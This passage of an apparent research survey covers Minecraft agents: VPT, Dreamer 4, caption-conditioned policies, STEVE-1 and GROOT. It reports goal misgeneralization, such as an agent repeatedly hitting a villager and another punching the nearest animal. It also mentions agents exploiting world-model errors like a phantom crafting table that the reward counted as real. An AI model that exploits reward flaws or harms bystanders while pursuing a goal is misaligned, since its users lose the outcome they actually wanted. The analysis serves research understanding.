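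But in the episodes where the villager dies, the agent keeps hitting him even though he yields no wood. A person who had mistaken him for a tree would eventually notice. The agent may continue because its goal is to hit things that look like trunks, or only because its perception doesn't improve while it is punching.

The difference may not be real for this kind of policy, because a network that turns images directly into key presses need not contain a separate belief that something is a tree and a separate desire for wood. Some experiments would still help. Researchers could give the agent all eight of the logs that earn points and see whether it still attacks the villager. They could also test it with a villager in other colors, or with a brown pillar that is not made of wood. If the agent attacked only when it needed logs and the object looked like a trunk, a perceptual error would be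 the better explanation. If it kept attacking when it already had plenty of wood, that would suggest its goal differed from the reward.

Jucys and colleagues ran a test similar to the first one, but without the villager. They gave the agent enough logs for a crafting table at the start of the game. On the first try, it opened its inventory, picked up the logs, dropped them and went to cut down a tree. That looks like an agent following a routine instead of pursuing an outcome, but the researchers needed more than 500 further episodes to see this behavior again. In most of them, the agent used the logs as it should.

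They also placed the agent, holding an iron pickaxe, in front of a tree and a block of diamond ore. A diamond is worth about 20 times as much as a log. The agent went for the tree in the first attempt and the ore in the second. Two attempts are too few to show much, and wood is still useful to an agent that hasn't made a diamond pickaxe yet.

Looking inside the network did not settle the matter either. The agent has no list of steps to follow and has access to only the last 6.4 seconds of play, although a successful episode takes three to ten minutes. Its network draws mostly on the last three or four frames and a few older ones, such as those showing the message that appears after it makes a stone pickaxe. The researchers guess that it uses the older frames to track its progress. They then replayed an episode with the villager, switching off 8,192 parts of the network one at a time. None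 of these changes made any difference when the agent was nearly certain to attack.

In front of a real tree, the agent often gives the attack action a probability above 99.99 percent, so the researchers tried a simple safeguard that blocked every attack with a probability below 99 percent. In a preliminary test, the agent left the villager alone, carefully cut down a tree and made a wooden pickaxe, but the safeguard then left it stuck trying to dig through the grass.

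The reward table matters whichever explanation is right. It has no entry for villagers, so the agent lost only time by killing one during reinforcement learning. Even an agent that recognized villagers perfectly would have received no penalty for hitting them.

### Which stage of training was responsible

Any of the three stages of training could have led to the villager's death by teaching the agent to hit anything that looks like a tree. The agent trained first on the full set of videos, then on the early-game ones, and finally by reinforcement learning with the reward table. Players in the videos spend much of their first few minutes hitting trees. Reinforcement learning then had the agent begin more than a million episodes with the same task, which may have made the behavior far more certain.

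Jucys and colleagues studied only the final agent, so their experiment can't separate these possibilities. A direct test would put the foundation model and the early-game model in front of the same villager. If they attack him as often as the final agent does, imitation is enough to explain the behavior. If they rarely attack, the reward stage created or strengthened it. The comparison should include only episodes in which the model reaches the villager, because the cloned models wander more. Baker and colleagues released trained weights, so the test wouldn't require repeating the training.

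Even this would describe only one set of models. Jucys and colleagues compare themselves to a biology lab with a single rat. They note that networks trained the same way from different random starting weights can perform equally well on familiar tasks and still behave differently in unusual situations, such as when a villager stands still under leaves. Showing that the reward stage generally causes such attacks would take several complete training runs.

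The KL penalty makes the stages even harder to tell apart, because it is meant to carry habits from the cloned policy into the reward-trained one. When the final agent does something useful that isn't in the table, such as eating, the penalty may have preserved that habit. It can also preserve bad habits.

### Dreamer 4: practicing in a learned copy of the game

The diamond pickaxe agent needed recordings and then a huge amount of practice in the real game. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) asked whether an agent could learn to reach diamonds from recordings alone, without playing Minecraft during training. Their system, Dreamer 4, first trains a world model, a network that predicts what the screen will show after a given action. The agent then practices inside its predictions.

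*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that all the Minecraft agents trained with an earlier version of Dreamer found diamonds within 100 million steps of play, starting from scratch and using no human data. VPT's run from random weights, by contrast, never learned to collect logs. Hafner and colleagues point out that the earlier Dreamer had direct information about its inventory and could craft through simple commands, whereas VPT's agents had to move items around with a mouse. An agent's need for recordings depends heavily on how hard the controls make it to reach a first success by chance.

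Dreamer 4 uses a mouse and keyboard. It trained on 2,541 hours of play by VPT's contractors, including their true actions and a log of game events, such as mining a block or crafting an item. Hafner and colleagues write that this is 100 times less data than VPT used, but they count the 270,000 hours of online video that OpenAI collected before filtering. VPT's foundation model trained on roughly 70,000 hours, about 28 times as much as Dreamer 4.

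Training has three phases, and the first doesn't use reward. In this phase, the world model learns to predict video from past frames and actions, so it learns what happens when a player hits a tree but not whether that is good.

The second phase adds a reward. The researchers defined 20 tasks, such as mining a log, placing a furnace and crafting an iron pickaxe, and used the event log to mark when a contractor completed one. Each completion counts as a reward. They then trained two additional parts of the network on these labeled recordings, a policy that copies the contractors' actions given the current task and a reward model that predicts the reward from the screen and the current task.

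In the third phase, the agent practices by reinforcement learning inside the world model. The policy picks actions, the world model predicts the resulting frames, and the reward model scores them. Training then makes actions that turn out better than expected more likely and the others less likely. How much better or worse they were doesn't affect the update, so Hafner and colleagues didn't need to balance the tasks with a points table like VPT's.

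An agent that practices in a predicted world can exploit mistakes in the predictions. To limit this, the researchers gave the world model the agent's actions but not its task. Otherwise the model might learn to show diamonds whenever the task is to find them, since the recordings labeled with that task are ones in which a player succeeded. For a similar reason, they trained its predictions on ordinary play rather than a selection of successes.

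They also added a KL penalty to keep the policy close to its cloned version, but with the two policies in the opposite order from the way Baker and colleagues write it:

KL(π_θ, π_prior) = Σ_a π_θ(a) log [π_θ(a) / π_prior(a)]

Here π_prior is the frozen cloned policy. Suppose again that the clone opens the inventory with probability 0.02. If the agent stops opening it entirely, this version of the penalty is only about 0.02, whereas VPT's has no upper limit. Dreamer 4's penalty becomes large when the agent does something that players almost never do, so it mainly keeps the agent from straying from their behavior, while VPT's mainly keeps it from forgetting what the clone learned. Hafner and colleagues chose this order to keep the policy's behavior reasonable.

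Straying would be risky, because the world model is not an exact copy of the game. In one test, people playing inside it attempted 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, and completed 14. In the best earlier Minecraft world model the researchers tested, people completed five. However, Dreamer 4's world model keeps track of only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the inventory sometimes become unclear or change over time. The phantom crafting table was also an inventory item, which the reward function counted as real. Hafner and colleagues don't report any such exploit in Dreamer 4, but these inventory errors are a natural place to look for one.

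### What the reward added to Dreamer 4

The researchers tested each agent in 1,000 episodes of the real game. Every episode lasted 60 minutes and started in a random world with an empty inventory. They also tested versions without some of the training steps, which shows what each step contributed:

| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT's early-game model, before reinforcement learning | 0% | 0% | 0% |
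| Clone of contractor play, given no task | 8.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Clone of contractor play, given the current task | 53.8% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Clone built on the world model, given no task | 38.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Clone built on the world model, given the current task | 89.4% | 16.9% | 0% |
| Dreamer 4, with reinforcement learning added | 90.1% | 29.0% | 0.7% |

Dreamer 4 found diamonds in seven of 1,000 episodes (0.7 percent), and none of the cloned agents found any. If Dreamer 4 and the best clone were equally likely to find diamonds, there would be a 1 in 128 chance that all seven successes came from Dreamer 4. The difference is therefore probably real, though seven successes are too few to measure the rate precisely.

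This is much lower than the VPT agent's rate of almost 20 percent, and Dreamer 4 had an hour for each attempt instead of ten minutes. But the VPT agent had practiced in the real game for around 200,000 hours. Hafner and colleagues were interested in cases where this is impractical, such as training a robot that could hurt someone while it learns.

Reinforcement learning made little difference to the early steps. The best clone already made a stone pickaxe in 89.4 percent of episodes, and the reward raised this by less than one percentage point. Reinforcement learning helped most with the hardest items and also made the agent faster. In successful episodes, Dreamer 4 reached an iron pickaxe after 13.3 minutes on average, compared with 17.0 for the best clone.

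For most of the sequence, telling the policy which task to do helped more than reinforcement learning did. With the same world model and recordings, the cloned policy made stone pickaxes more than twice as often when it had the current task as an input. This fits the earlier account of cloned policies as mixtures of goals.

People chose the tasks, however. During the test, the agent worked through a fixed list of 25 steps, beginning with 10 logs and 20 planks and ending with as many diamonds as it could find. The list partly replaces VPT's reward table, because it specifies what to make and in what order. VPT's agent had to learn the order from its rewards and recordings. Hafner and colleagues suggest future research on discovering such intermediate goals automatically.

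Dreamer 4 may also offer a way to use online video without labeling every action first. The researchers trained versions of the world model on all 2,541 hours of video but gave them the players' actions for only part of it. With actions for 100 hours, the model's predictions scored 85 percent as well as those of the version given all the actions on one measure of image accuracy, and equally well on another. VPT's inverse dynamics model needed a similar amount of labeled play. All the video in this experiment came from contractors, so it doesn't show how well the method would work on more varied online recordings.

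Unlike the VPT agent, Dreamer 4 lets the user choose among 20 tasks. Hafner and colleagues expect that written descriptions could easily replace the fixed set of task codes. But each task still needs an event in the game's log that marks its completion, and the log has no event for building a nice house.

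## Steering with players' commentary

Players' commentary can reveal goals that the game doesn't log. Many people talk while they record their play, and Baker and colleagues noticed that they sometimes announce what they are about to do, as in "Let's go chop some trees to make a wooden axe". In a preliminary experiment at the end of the VPT paper, Baker and colleagues gave a policy these words as an extra input, hoping that a user could later type a similar sentence and get the matching behavior.

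Researchers call this goal conditioning. Dreamer 4 is conditioned on a fixed set of tasks, but with ordinary language nobody has to list the tasks in advance. A user could also ask for things that are hard to write a reward function for, such as a castle with a moat.

### Adding captions to the policy

About 17,000 hours of the videos came with closed captions. The researchers cut these videos into 30-second chunks and joined each chunk's captions into one text, along with the caption lines just before and after the chunk. An OpenAI model turned each text into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that represents its meaning.

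The policy already converts each frame into an internal representation, x_t, before its later layers combine the frames over time. Baker and colleagues trained a small network, f, to convert the text embedding e into the same format, and added the two:

x_t → x_t + f(e)

They then continued training a VPT foundation model by behavior cloning for four passes through the captioned videos. The model still predicted the player's next action, but from both the frames and the text.

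All 600 frames in a chunk get the same text, so the first frame is paired with words the player may not say until half a minute later. The text can include a plan, a description of the screen and a remark about something that has already happened.

### Seven sentences

The researchers tested the policy with seven sentences, running 1,000 five-minute episodes for each:

| Sentence | Result compared with the other sentences |
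|---|---|
| "I'm going to explore" | Traveled farther |
| "I'm going to find water" | Traveled farther |
| "I'm going to collect seeds" | Collected more wheat seeds |
| "I'm going to chop wood" | Collected more oak logs |
| "I'm going to collect dirt" | Collected more dirt |
| "I'm going to dig as far as possible" | Collected more dirt |
| "I'm going to make a house" | No clear progress toward a house |

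Only the sentence changed between sets of episodes, so the differences are good evidence that the policy responded to the text. As a side effect, the agent traveled more when the sentence was about seeds, probably because seeds come from grass, which doesn't grow everywhere.

The request for wood may have had little practical effect. *STEVE-1* (Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues, 2023) compared a later agent with both the captioned model and VPT's early-game model, which takes no instructions. Dividing the reported ratios suggests that the captioned model, given the right sentence, collected about 23 times as much dirt as the early-game model and 2.7 times as many seeds, but only 1.1 times as many logs. It also had twice as long to collect them. The early-game model cuts down trees without being asked, so it is harder to beat on wood than on dirt. The two VPT models had also trained on different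 videos, so the text doesn't account for the whole difference.

Baker and colleagues could not get the agent to gather flowers or hunt animals. Players do both less often than they collect wood, seeds or dirt, and hunting is also harder. The researchers also watched videos of the agent when the sentence told it to build a house, and were not convinced that the sentence brought it any closer to building one. Five minutes is short for this task, since the contractors had ten, but an agent that had understood the request should at least have started collecting material for walls.

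The researchers also placed the agent in front of an open crafting window with various materials and gave it a sentence naming an item to make. The sentence had no significant effect on what the agent crafted. When told to make a wooden pickaxe, it often made a stone one, which is stronger, if it had the materials. Baker and colleagues concluded that the steering was "too weak to be practically useful".

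### Why the agent made the stone pickaxe

The researchers attribute this to the agent following what players usually craft with those materials. Bayes' rule shows how this can happen even if the policy has learned from the captions perfectly. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

Suppose 1,000 recorded players have the materials for either pickaxe, and 900 make the stone one and 100 the wooden one. Suppose also that the captions mention making a wooden pickaxe for 9 percent of the players who make the wooden one and 4 percent of those who make the stone one. Some of the players who make the stone one might be talking about the wooden pickaxe they made a moment ago. The captions then mention making a wooden pickaxe for 45 players, of whom 36 make the stone one and only 9, or 20 percent, make the wooden one.

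In general, for a situation o, a sentence c and an action a,

P(a | o, c) ∝ P(a | o) × P(c | o, a)

The first term is the players' habit, and the second is how likely the sentence is when they take that action. In the example, the sentence is 9/4 = 2.25 times as likely with a wooden pickaxe as with a stone one. This raises the odds of a wooden pickaxe from 1 to 9 to 1 to 4. The sentence would have to be much more informative to overcome the habit:

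| How many times likelier the sentence is with a wooden pickaxe | Probability that the clone makes one |
|---|---|
| 1 (no information) | 10% |
| 2.25 | 20% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 81 | 90% |

A clone that makes the wooden pickaxe 20 percent of the time correctly predicts what the recorded players did. But a user who types "I'm going to craft a wooden pickaxe" almost certainly wants one, because she is making a request, whereas the players were chatting as they worked. As with the mixture over goals, more recordings of the same kind would not fix this.

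The policy may not learn even this much. In the example, a clone without captions has an average loss of 0.325 nats when it chooses a pickaxe, and adding captions can lower this to 0.323 at best. Training therefore does very little to make the network use the text here. STEVE-1 uses classifier-free guidance, which counters a weak response by exaggerating the difference that the text makes.

### The same failure in robots

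Robots that follow written instructions have a similar problem, even though their training instructions describe the task accurately. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy on camera images alone. Because the scene was usually enough to work out the task, the policy completed 44.6 percent of its attempts at 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8 percent for one that received instructions.

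They explain this with a bound from information theory:

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left side is how much the instruction ℓ and the action a reveal about each other once the image v is known. The right side is how uncertain the instruction is, given the image. If an image of a cabinet always comes with the instruction "open the cabinet", the right side is zero and the instruction gives the policy no extra information about which action to take. In another set of tests, where several tasks shared the same scene, the policy without instructions succeeded 9.8 percent of the time and the one with instructions succeeded 97.4 percent of the time.

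This may partly explain which sentences worked in Minecraft. A player standing in a field could dig, explore or cut down a tree, so the words help to predict what she does next. If she has a crafting window open with cobblestone in it, she is probably making a stone tool, so the words add less. But the request for flowers also failed, even though a player in a field could pick flowers, so a scene that leaves the task open is not enough for a sentence to work.

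*When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng et al., 2026) tested robot models in familiar scenes with instructions for a different task. The best of the three main models touched the object it was supposed to pick up in 30.8 percent of trials and the object from its training task in 65.6 percent. In one group of tasks, removing the familiar object raised the models' average success rate from 20 to 40 percent.

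*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports that two current robot models reacted strongly to empty instructions and to words about direction, but much less to rephrased instructions or to the names of objects that weren't there.

### What commentary adds to the picture

Commentary can reveal a purpose that the screen doesn't show. *Thought Cloning* (Hu and Clune, 2023) gives the example of a player who says "I need to gather wood to build a shelter before nightfall" while walking toward a tree. In the earlier example of the wood gatherers, a remark about a house would help distinguish house-builders from miners, just as a plank floor did. When the agent plays, however, the sentence comes from the user, so it is evidence of what she wants, unlike a floor that the agent has laid by chance.

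But players who post videos are talking to an audience. For *Towards Automated Let's Play Commentary*, Guzdial, Shah and Riedl (2018) watched hours of videos of people commenting on their own play. They note that these players have to talk almost constantly to keep viewers engaged, even when nothing is happening in the game. The most common remarks were reactions to events on screen, followed by stories about things outside the game. Some players also spoke as a character. The researchers ranked these types only roughly and published no counts, but they did not list announcing a plan as a category.

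Instructional videos have the same problem. *HowTo100M* (2019), which introduced a collection of narrated how-to videos, checked 400 short clips against their captions. In 51 percent of the clips, at least one object or action mentioned in the caption was visible. This test is generous, because a visible object may not be the one the person is about to use.

Hu and Clune expect that language models could filter out remarks such as "please subscribe to my channel". Remarks about the game that don't describe the player's own plans are harder to filter. For example, someone making a stone pickaxe in a tutorial may tell beginners to make a wooden one first. That advice is on topic and sincere, but it makes the captions worse evidence of what the player will do.

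### Words and actions out of step

VPT's 30-second chunks add a timing problem. Suppose a player is fishing and says "I'm going to chop wood" two seconds before a chunk ends. The policy receives that sentence with 28 seconds of fishing. The chopping begins in the next chunk, which includes the sentence only if it was the last thing the player said before the new chunk began.

Researchers can select clips whose words better match the picture. *MineDojo* (2022), which also uses narrated Minecraft videos, selected 640,000 clips by searching transcripts for the names of creatures, blocks and items. In *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft* (2023), Jiang, Yue and colleagues still found the match between text and video in MineDojo's database "totally a catastrophe". They transcribed the speech again, cut the clips where the scene changed, and favored clips in which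 the object mentioned took up more of the screen.

This suited their purpose of training a model that recognizes when an agent is getting close to its target. As a filter for intent, it would discard some of the most useful remarks, because a player who says "let's find a cave" usually can't see one yet.

### What players leave unsaid

People also leave out what they expect their listeners to know. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) applies this idea from linguistics to image captions, in which people tend to omit the number of objects and their relative positions. Minecraft players probably make similar omissions in their commentary. For example, someone building beside a village has no reason to say that she won't destroy the other houses.

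A user who asks for a house will probably leave this out too. The agent then has to follow the players' habits, which works if she shares them. If she wants something unusual, such as leaving the village chests alone, she has to say so, but the recordings may contain few similar sentences for the policy to learn from.

The same tendency can make commentary more informative about unusual choices. A player who makes a wooden pickaxe when she could have a stone one may well explain why, because viewers would wonder. If most such players explained their choice, the ratio in the pickaxe example would be much higher than 2.25, but nobody has measured the ratio for VPT's captions.

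### Recording speech on purpose

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by paying people to think aloud. For *Game-TARS*, ByteDance's annotators spoke their thoughts while playing, at least three times a minute. Software transcribed and cleaned up the speech, then moved each thought to the later action it seemed to concern. This addresses the problems with audience and timing, but gives up the free labels that make online video attractive. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) describes a similar recording method for games whose rules and goals players have to discover. Participants first had to pass a practice level while thinking aloud.

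Baker and colleagues suggested another use for commentary, which was to have the model predict the player's words as well as her actions. Hu and Clune, one of whom worked on VPT, built an agent that first generates a thought and then chooses an action based on it. For a task m and a recorded thought th_t, each step adds this to the training loss:

−α log π(th_t | m, o_1, …, o_t, th_1, …, th_(t−1)) − log π(a_t | m, o_1, …, o_t, th_t)

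The first term trains the agent to predict the thought, the second trains it to predict the action, and α sets the balance between them. In a simple grid world, this agent learned faster than ordinary behavior cloning and eventually solved more tasks.

However, the thoughts in that experiment came from a program that solved each task by fixed rules. Hu and Clune translated its internal plans into sentences such as "open red door to explore", so, apart from some random noise they added, each thought was the true reason for the action. The experiment supports learning from accurate thoughts, but it doesn't test whether a YouTube player's remarks are accurate enough.

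Speech between players may be closer to what a user would say to an agent. The dataset *PLAICraft* (He, 2025) records Minecraft players' voice chat, synchronized with their screens, keys and mouse movements. When one player asks another to fetch wood, the request concerns the listener's next actions rather than the speaker's. A policy trained on such requests would have to learn from what the listener did, even when it wasn't what the speaker had asked for.

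## STEVE-1: telling a cloned player what to do

Gameplay recordings show what players did next, which their words predict poorly. Lifshitz and colleagues used this to turn VPT into STEVE-1, an agent that follows short instructions such as "chop a tree". For each moment in a recording, they took the scene a few seconds later as the goal and trained the policy as if someone had asked the player to reach it. Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced this technique, called hindsight relabeling, in *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), with a recording's final frame as the goal.

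A label made this way always matches the video. If a player talks about wooden pickaxes while making a stone one, a caption taken from her speech is misleading, but the hindsight label shows the stone pickaxe. The labels also take almost no human effort, because a program can produce them without anyone watching the recordings.

### Goals made from short clips

STEVE-1 represents goals with MineCLIP, a model introduced in *MineDojo*. MineCLIP turns a sentence or a 16-frame clip (0.8 seconds of play) into an embedding. It learned from narrated Minecraft videos to give similar embeddings to a clip and the words spoken with it. *MineDojo* used it as a reward function, giving an agent more reward the better its play matched a sentence. Lifshitz and colleagues note that an agent trained this way on 12 tasks could not do other tasks without more reinforcement learning. They therefore used MineCLIP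 to describe the goal rather than to score the result.

Their version of hindsight relabeling fits several goals into one stretch of play, so they call it packed hindsight relabeling:

1. Take a stretch of 640 frames, or 32 seconds.
2. From the first frame, jump ahead by a random number of frames between 15 and 200, and mark the frame there. Repeat until the end of the stretch.
3. Compute the MineCLIP embedding of the 16 frames that end at each mark.
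4. Give every frame the embedding from the next mark as its goal.

Suppose the first two marks fall at frames 90 and 250. If the player is hitting a tree in frames 75 to 90, all the first 90 frames get "hitting a tree" as their goal, including those where she is still walking toward it. If she has her inventory open in frames 235 to 250, the next 160 frames get "inventory open" as their goal. A stretch contains about six goals on average, so training also covers switching between goals.

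The researchers applied this to 54 million frames, about a month of continuous play. Contractors hired for VPT had recorded 39 million of them while building houses or trying to make a diamond pickaxe. VPT models produced the other 15 million by playing the game. To get more abrupt changes in activity, the researchers switched between two models at random during an episode and occasionally turned the agent to face a new direction.

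They changed VPT's network very little. Much as Baker and colleagues had done with captions, they added the goal embedding z to the internal representation x_t of each frame, using learned weights W and a learned constant b:

x_t → x_t + Wz + b

Training then minimizes the usual cloning loss, with the goal as an extra input. The researchers left the goal out one time in ten, so the same network also learned to predict what players do without being given their goal. This matters later, when a user gives the network an instruction.

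### From a sentence to a clip

Users can give STEVE-1 a clip directly. To let them type a request instead, Lifshitz and colleagues trained a second, much smaller network, called a prior. It takes the MineCLIP embedding of a sentence and generates the embedding of a clip that could match the sentence.

The prior learns from sentences paired with clips. The researchers labeled 2,000 clips by hand, which took a few hours and covered less than half an hour of play. They had the language model GPT-3.5 write another 8,000 instructions. For each of the 10,000 sentences, a program searched the recordings for the five clips with MineCLIP embeddings closest to its own, adding 50,000 pairs.

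Many of the clips found this way showed a player hitting a block without breaking it. Given such a clip as a goal, STEVE-1 avoided breaking blocks. A person would probably take the same clip to mean "break this block", since that is usually why players hit one. The researchers got around the problem by using the frames from eight steps later, by which time the block had often broken.

The prior doesn't need an example of every request. When the researchers retrained it without the instructions containing "dirt" or "dig", about a tenth of the total, STEVE-1 could still dig holes and collect dirt on request, because MineCLIP had already learned to match those words to gameplay.

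### What the $60 paid for

Lifshitz and colleagues put the cost of computing at $60, the price in May 2023 of renting a machine with eight graphics processors for 12 hours. This doesn't include training VPT or MineCLIP, or the contractors' wages. The researchers estimate that their fine-tuning added about 1 percent to the computing already used to train the model.

Most of STEVE-1's abilities seem to come from that earlier training. A network trained from random weights on the same recordings learned to collect dirt, but not to find and chop down trees. STEVE-1's own training uses no reward function, but the best starting point tested was a VPT model that Baker and colleagues had already trained with their hand-written reward for diamond pickaxes.

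### Making the policy listen

Even with a goal as input, the policy often behaved as if it had none. The same thing had happened with captioned VPT, where the players' habits outweighed the text. Lifshitz and colleagues dealt with this using classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generators. At each step, the network predicts the next action twice, once with the goal and once without it, and then exaggerates the difference:

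log π_guided(a) = (1 + λ) log π(a | o, z) − λ log π(a | o) + constant

Here o stands for the frames so far, λ is the guidance weight, and the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. *ACG* (2025), a paper on robot control, gives the same rule in terms of probabilities:

π_guided(a) ∝ π(a | o, z) × [π(a | o, z) / π(a | o)]^λ

If the goal makes an action more probable, guidance makes it more probable still. In the earlier pickaxe example, the request multiplied the odds of a wooden pickaxe by 2.25, which raised its probability from 10 to 20 percent. Guidance multiplies the odds by the same factor another λ times:

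| Guidance weight λ | Odds of a wooden pickaxe | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no guidance) | 0.25 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.56 | 36% |
| 3 | 2.8 | 74% |
| 6 | 32 | 97% |

With a weight of 6, the policy acts as if it had received seven independent hints, each as informative as the original request. Some exaggeration is reasonable for a real request, but the recordings don't show how much, so researchers have to find a good weight by testing the agent.

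Frans, Park and colleagues (2025) worked out when this exaggeration should help in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*. They describe guidance as multiplying the original policy's probability for each action by a factor raised to a power. They proved that the guided policy is at least as good as the original if the factor is larger for actions that lead to more reward. In their experiments, guidance sometimes doubled the success rate of policies cloned with goals, but performance fell once the weight became too large.

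The proof doesn't cover actions that merely accompany a goal. *PrefPI* (2026) explains that guidance amplifies any behavior that is more common with the condition than without it. Suppose players jump in 2 percent of frames overall but in 3 percent of frames just before they chop wood, because forests often grow on uneven ground. If the clone hasn't learned when the extra jumps are useful, a guidance weight of 6 makes it jump in about 27 percent of frames. *Habilis-β* (2026) warns of a related problem in robots, where strong guidance can cause overly aggressive motion.

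Guidance also can't create a response that the policy hasn't learned. If a request for a castle has no effect on the predicted actions, the ratio is 1 for every action, and raising it to any power leaves it at 1.

In STEVE-1's tests, the agent performed best with a guidance weight between 5 and 7, collecting 7.5 times as much dirt and 15 times as much wood as it did without guidance. Higher weights made it perform worse.

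### What STEVE-1 could do

Lifshitz and colleagues tested STEVE-1 on 11 short tasks, such as collecting seeds, breaking leaves and swimming, in episodes of two and a half minutes. The game provides simple measures of dirt, wood, seeds and distance traveled. When the researchers gave the right text instruction, the agent outdid both earlier versions of VPT on all four:

| Measure | Compared with VPT's early-game model, given no instruction | Compared with captioned VPT |
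|---|---|---|
| Dirt collected | 75 times | 3.3 times |
| Logs collected | 4.9 times | 4.4 times |
| Seeds collected | 22 times | 8.1 times |
| Distance traveled | 4.3 times | 2.2 times |

STEVE-1 achieved this in half the time that captioned VPT had, although its figures come from only ten episodes per instruction.

For a wider range of tasks, the researchers measured how close each episode came, at its closest moment, to the goal's MineCLIP embedding. Because MineCLIP both represents the goal and scores the result, this test can't detect details that MineCLIP fails to capture, so the researchers also watched the videos. The agent usually did each task most often when they asked for it, but it broke wood more than leaves, explored more than it swam, and swam more than it went underwater.

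The STEVE-1 paper reports that the agent robustly completed 12 of 13 tasks. The 13 tasks include two longer ones, building a tower and making planks, for which the researchers supplied the steps one at a time. At least one of the 12 successes therefore relied on this help.

The wording of a prompt strongly affected how much the agent collected. With the prompt "get dirt", it collected 9.2 blocks on average. With "get dirt, dig hole, dig dirt, gather a ton of dirt, collect dirt", it collected 26.7. Longer prompts also increased the amount of wood and seeds it collected. Users can get more dirt by repeating the request in different words, but they can't easily work out which wording will produce a specific amount.

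STEVE-1 also tended to interpret goals too broadly. Given a clip of someone punching a cow, it sometimes ran to the nearest animal and punched that instead. Lifshitz and colleagues relate this to goal misgeneralization. They point out that the behavior helps when no cows are nearby and the user would accept a substitute, but does harm when a cow is nearby. The tendency weakened with more training data. When told to look up and punch a tree, an earlier version often looked up and punched the air, while a later one walked to a tree first.

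### Supplying the steps

STEVE-1 almost never succeeded when the researchers asked directly for a tower or for planks. They then tried prompt chaining, in which they first gave it a clip of someone collecting the material and, after a fixed number of steps, a clip of the final task. This raised the success rate to 50 percent for towers and 70 percent for planks.

The labeling method helps explain why direct requests failed. The policy was trained only on goals that a player reached within 200 frames, or ten seconds. Lifshitz and colleagues tried limits of 300 and 400 frames, but performance fell. The further away a goal is, the less a player's current action has to do with it. A player who will be standing on a tower in a minute may now be eating, looking for dirt or running from a zombie.

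With chaining, the researchers decided that the agent should collect blocks before building a tower. Other projects leave such decisions to a planner. *CrafterDojo* (2025) rebuilt the STEVE-1 method in Crafter, a simpler game modeled on Minecraft. On its own, the agent never made an iron pickaxe and found a diamond in 1 percent of attempts. When a planner broke these goals into steps, the agent made the pickaxe in 22 percent of attempts and found a diamond in 7 percent. A better planner raised the pickaxe rate to 44 percent but left the diamond rate unchanged. *From Entity-Centric to Goal-Oriented Graphs* (2025) likewise uses STEVE-1 only to turn a language model's steps into key presses and mouse movements, because STEVE-1 can't carry out complex tasks directly.

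Building a house is harder to break into steps this way. Lifshitz and colleagues write that STEVE-1 can't build one. A planner could prompt STEVE-1 for wood and then for a wall, but a clip of a wall being built in another world doesn't show where the user wants the new wall.

### When an accident becomes a goal

Hindsight relabeling treats whatever happened as if the player had wanted it. If she is running from a zombie and falls into a lake, the program may mark the moment she lands in the water as her goal, and her escape is then used as an example of how to go swimming. In the 15 million frames generated by VPT models, there was no player with a plan at all. Lifshitz and colleagues chose the marked frames at random, partly for simplicity and partly to cover a wide range of goals. They suggest that future work could pick more meaningful moments.

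This is often harmless, because the player's actions did take her to the water, and a user who asks to go swimming may not care how the agent gets there. It becomes a problem when an accident is the quickest way to produce the same scene.

Suppose 1,000 recorded players stand at the edge of a ravine. Sixty slip off and reach the bottom within ten seconds. Eighty start to climb down carefully, and half of them reach the bottom in that time. The other 860 players stay at the top. If the program sets each recording's goal from the frame ten seconds later, 100 recordings get the goal "being at the bottom", and 60 of those show falls. A perfect clone given this goal therefore steps off the edge 60 percent of the time, although none of the recorded players meant to fall.

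Guidance makes this worse. Every player who stepped off reached the bottom in time, compared with half of those who climbed, so stepping off was twice as likely to meet the goal. A guidance weight of 6 therefore multiplies the odds of stepping off by 2^6 = 64, from 1.5 to 96, and the agent steps off about 99 percent of the time. It reaches the bottom within ten seconds more often, but the user presumably wanted to arrive unhurt. She can ask for that only if the clip's embedding captures the small row of hearts that shows a player's health.

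The numbers are invented, and Lifshitz and colleagues didn't measure how many of their goals players had reached by accident. A researcher could estimate the share by showing people the footage before a sample of marked frames and asking whether the player seemed to be trying to reach each scene.

### What a user can't ask for with a clip

Even if every goal in the recordings were intentional, a clip of less than a second would leave out much of what users want. For example, a user might ask the agent to collect ten logs from the forest without damaging the village, and to stop when it has them.

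The clip can show a player breaking a log, but breaking the tenth log looks almost the same as breaking the first. The on-screen item count changes, but it is tiny, and nothing in STEVE-1's tests suggests that the agent uses it. The user also can't show that the village is off limits. A clip of an intact village could mean "leave this alone" or "go here", and the policy has learned only to bring about the scene in the clip.

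A clip shows something about how the player acts, such as how she is moving and what she is holding, but it covers only the final moment. Two players who end up holding a log look alike, even if one took it from a tree and the other from a villager's wall.

The training method also doesn't define when the policy should stop. In the relabeled recordings, every frame labeled with a goal comes before the player reaches it, and then the goal changes. The policy therefore has no examples of what to do after reaching a goal if the user hasn't given it another. In the chained tasks, the researchers set a fixed number of steps for collecting.

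Users need a way to specify the goal other than putting all of these conditions into one sentence. The prior turns the sentence into the embedding of a clip, and the policy has trained only on embeddings of real clips, so it has had no chance to learn what "ten" or "without damage" would require.

### GROOT: showing the whole procedure

In *GROOT*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) let the user supply a longer reference video. They argue that a video can show the steps in building a house and their order, while a picture of the finished house doesn't.

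GROOT has two parts, which train together without text labels. An encoder compresses a whole recording into a goal embedding g, and a policy uses g to predict the player's actions in that recording. The danger is that the encoder will simply pass on a list of key presses. The loss therefore has two terms, shown here in simplified form:

−Σ_t log π(a_t | o_1, …, o_t, g) + β × KL(q, p)

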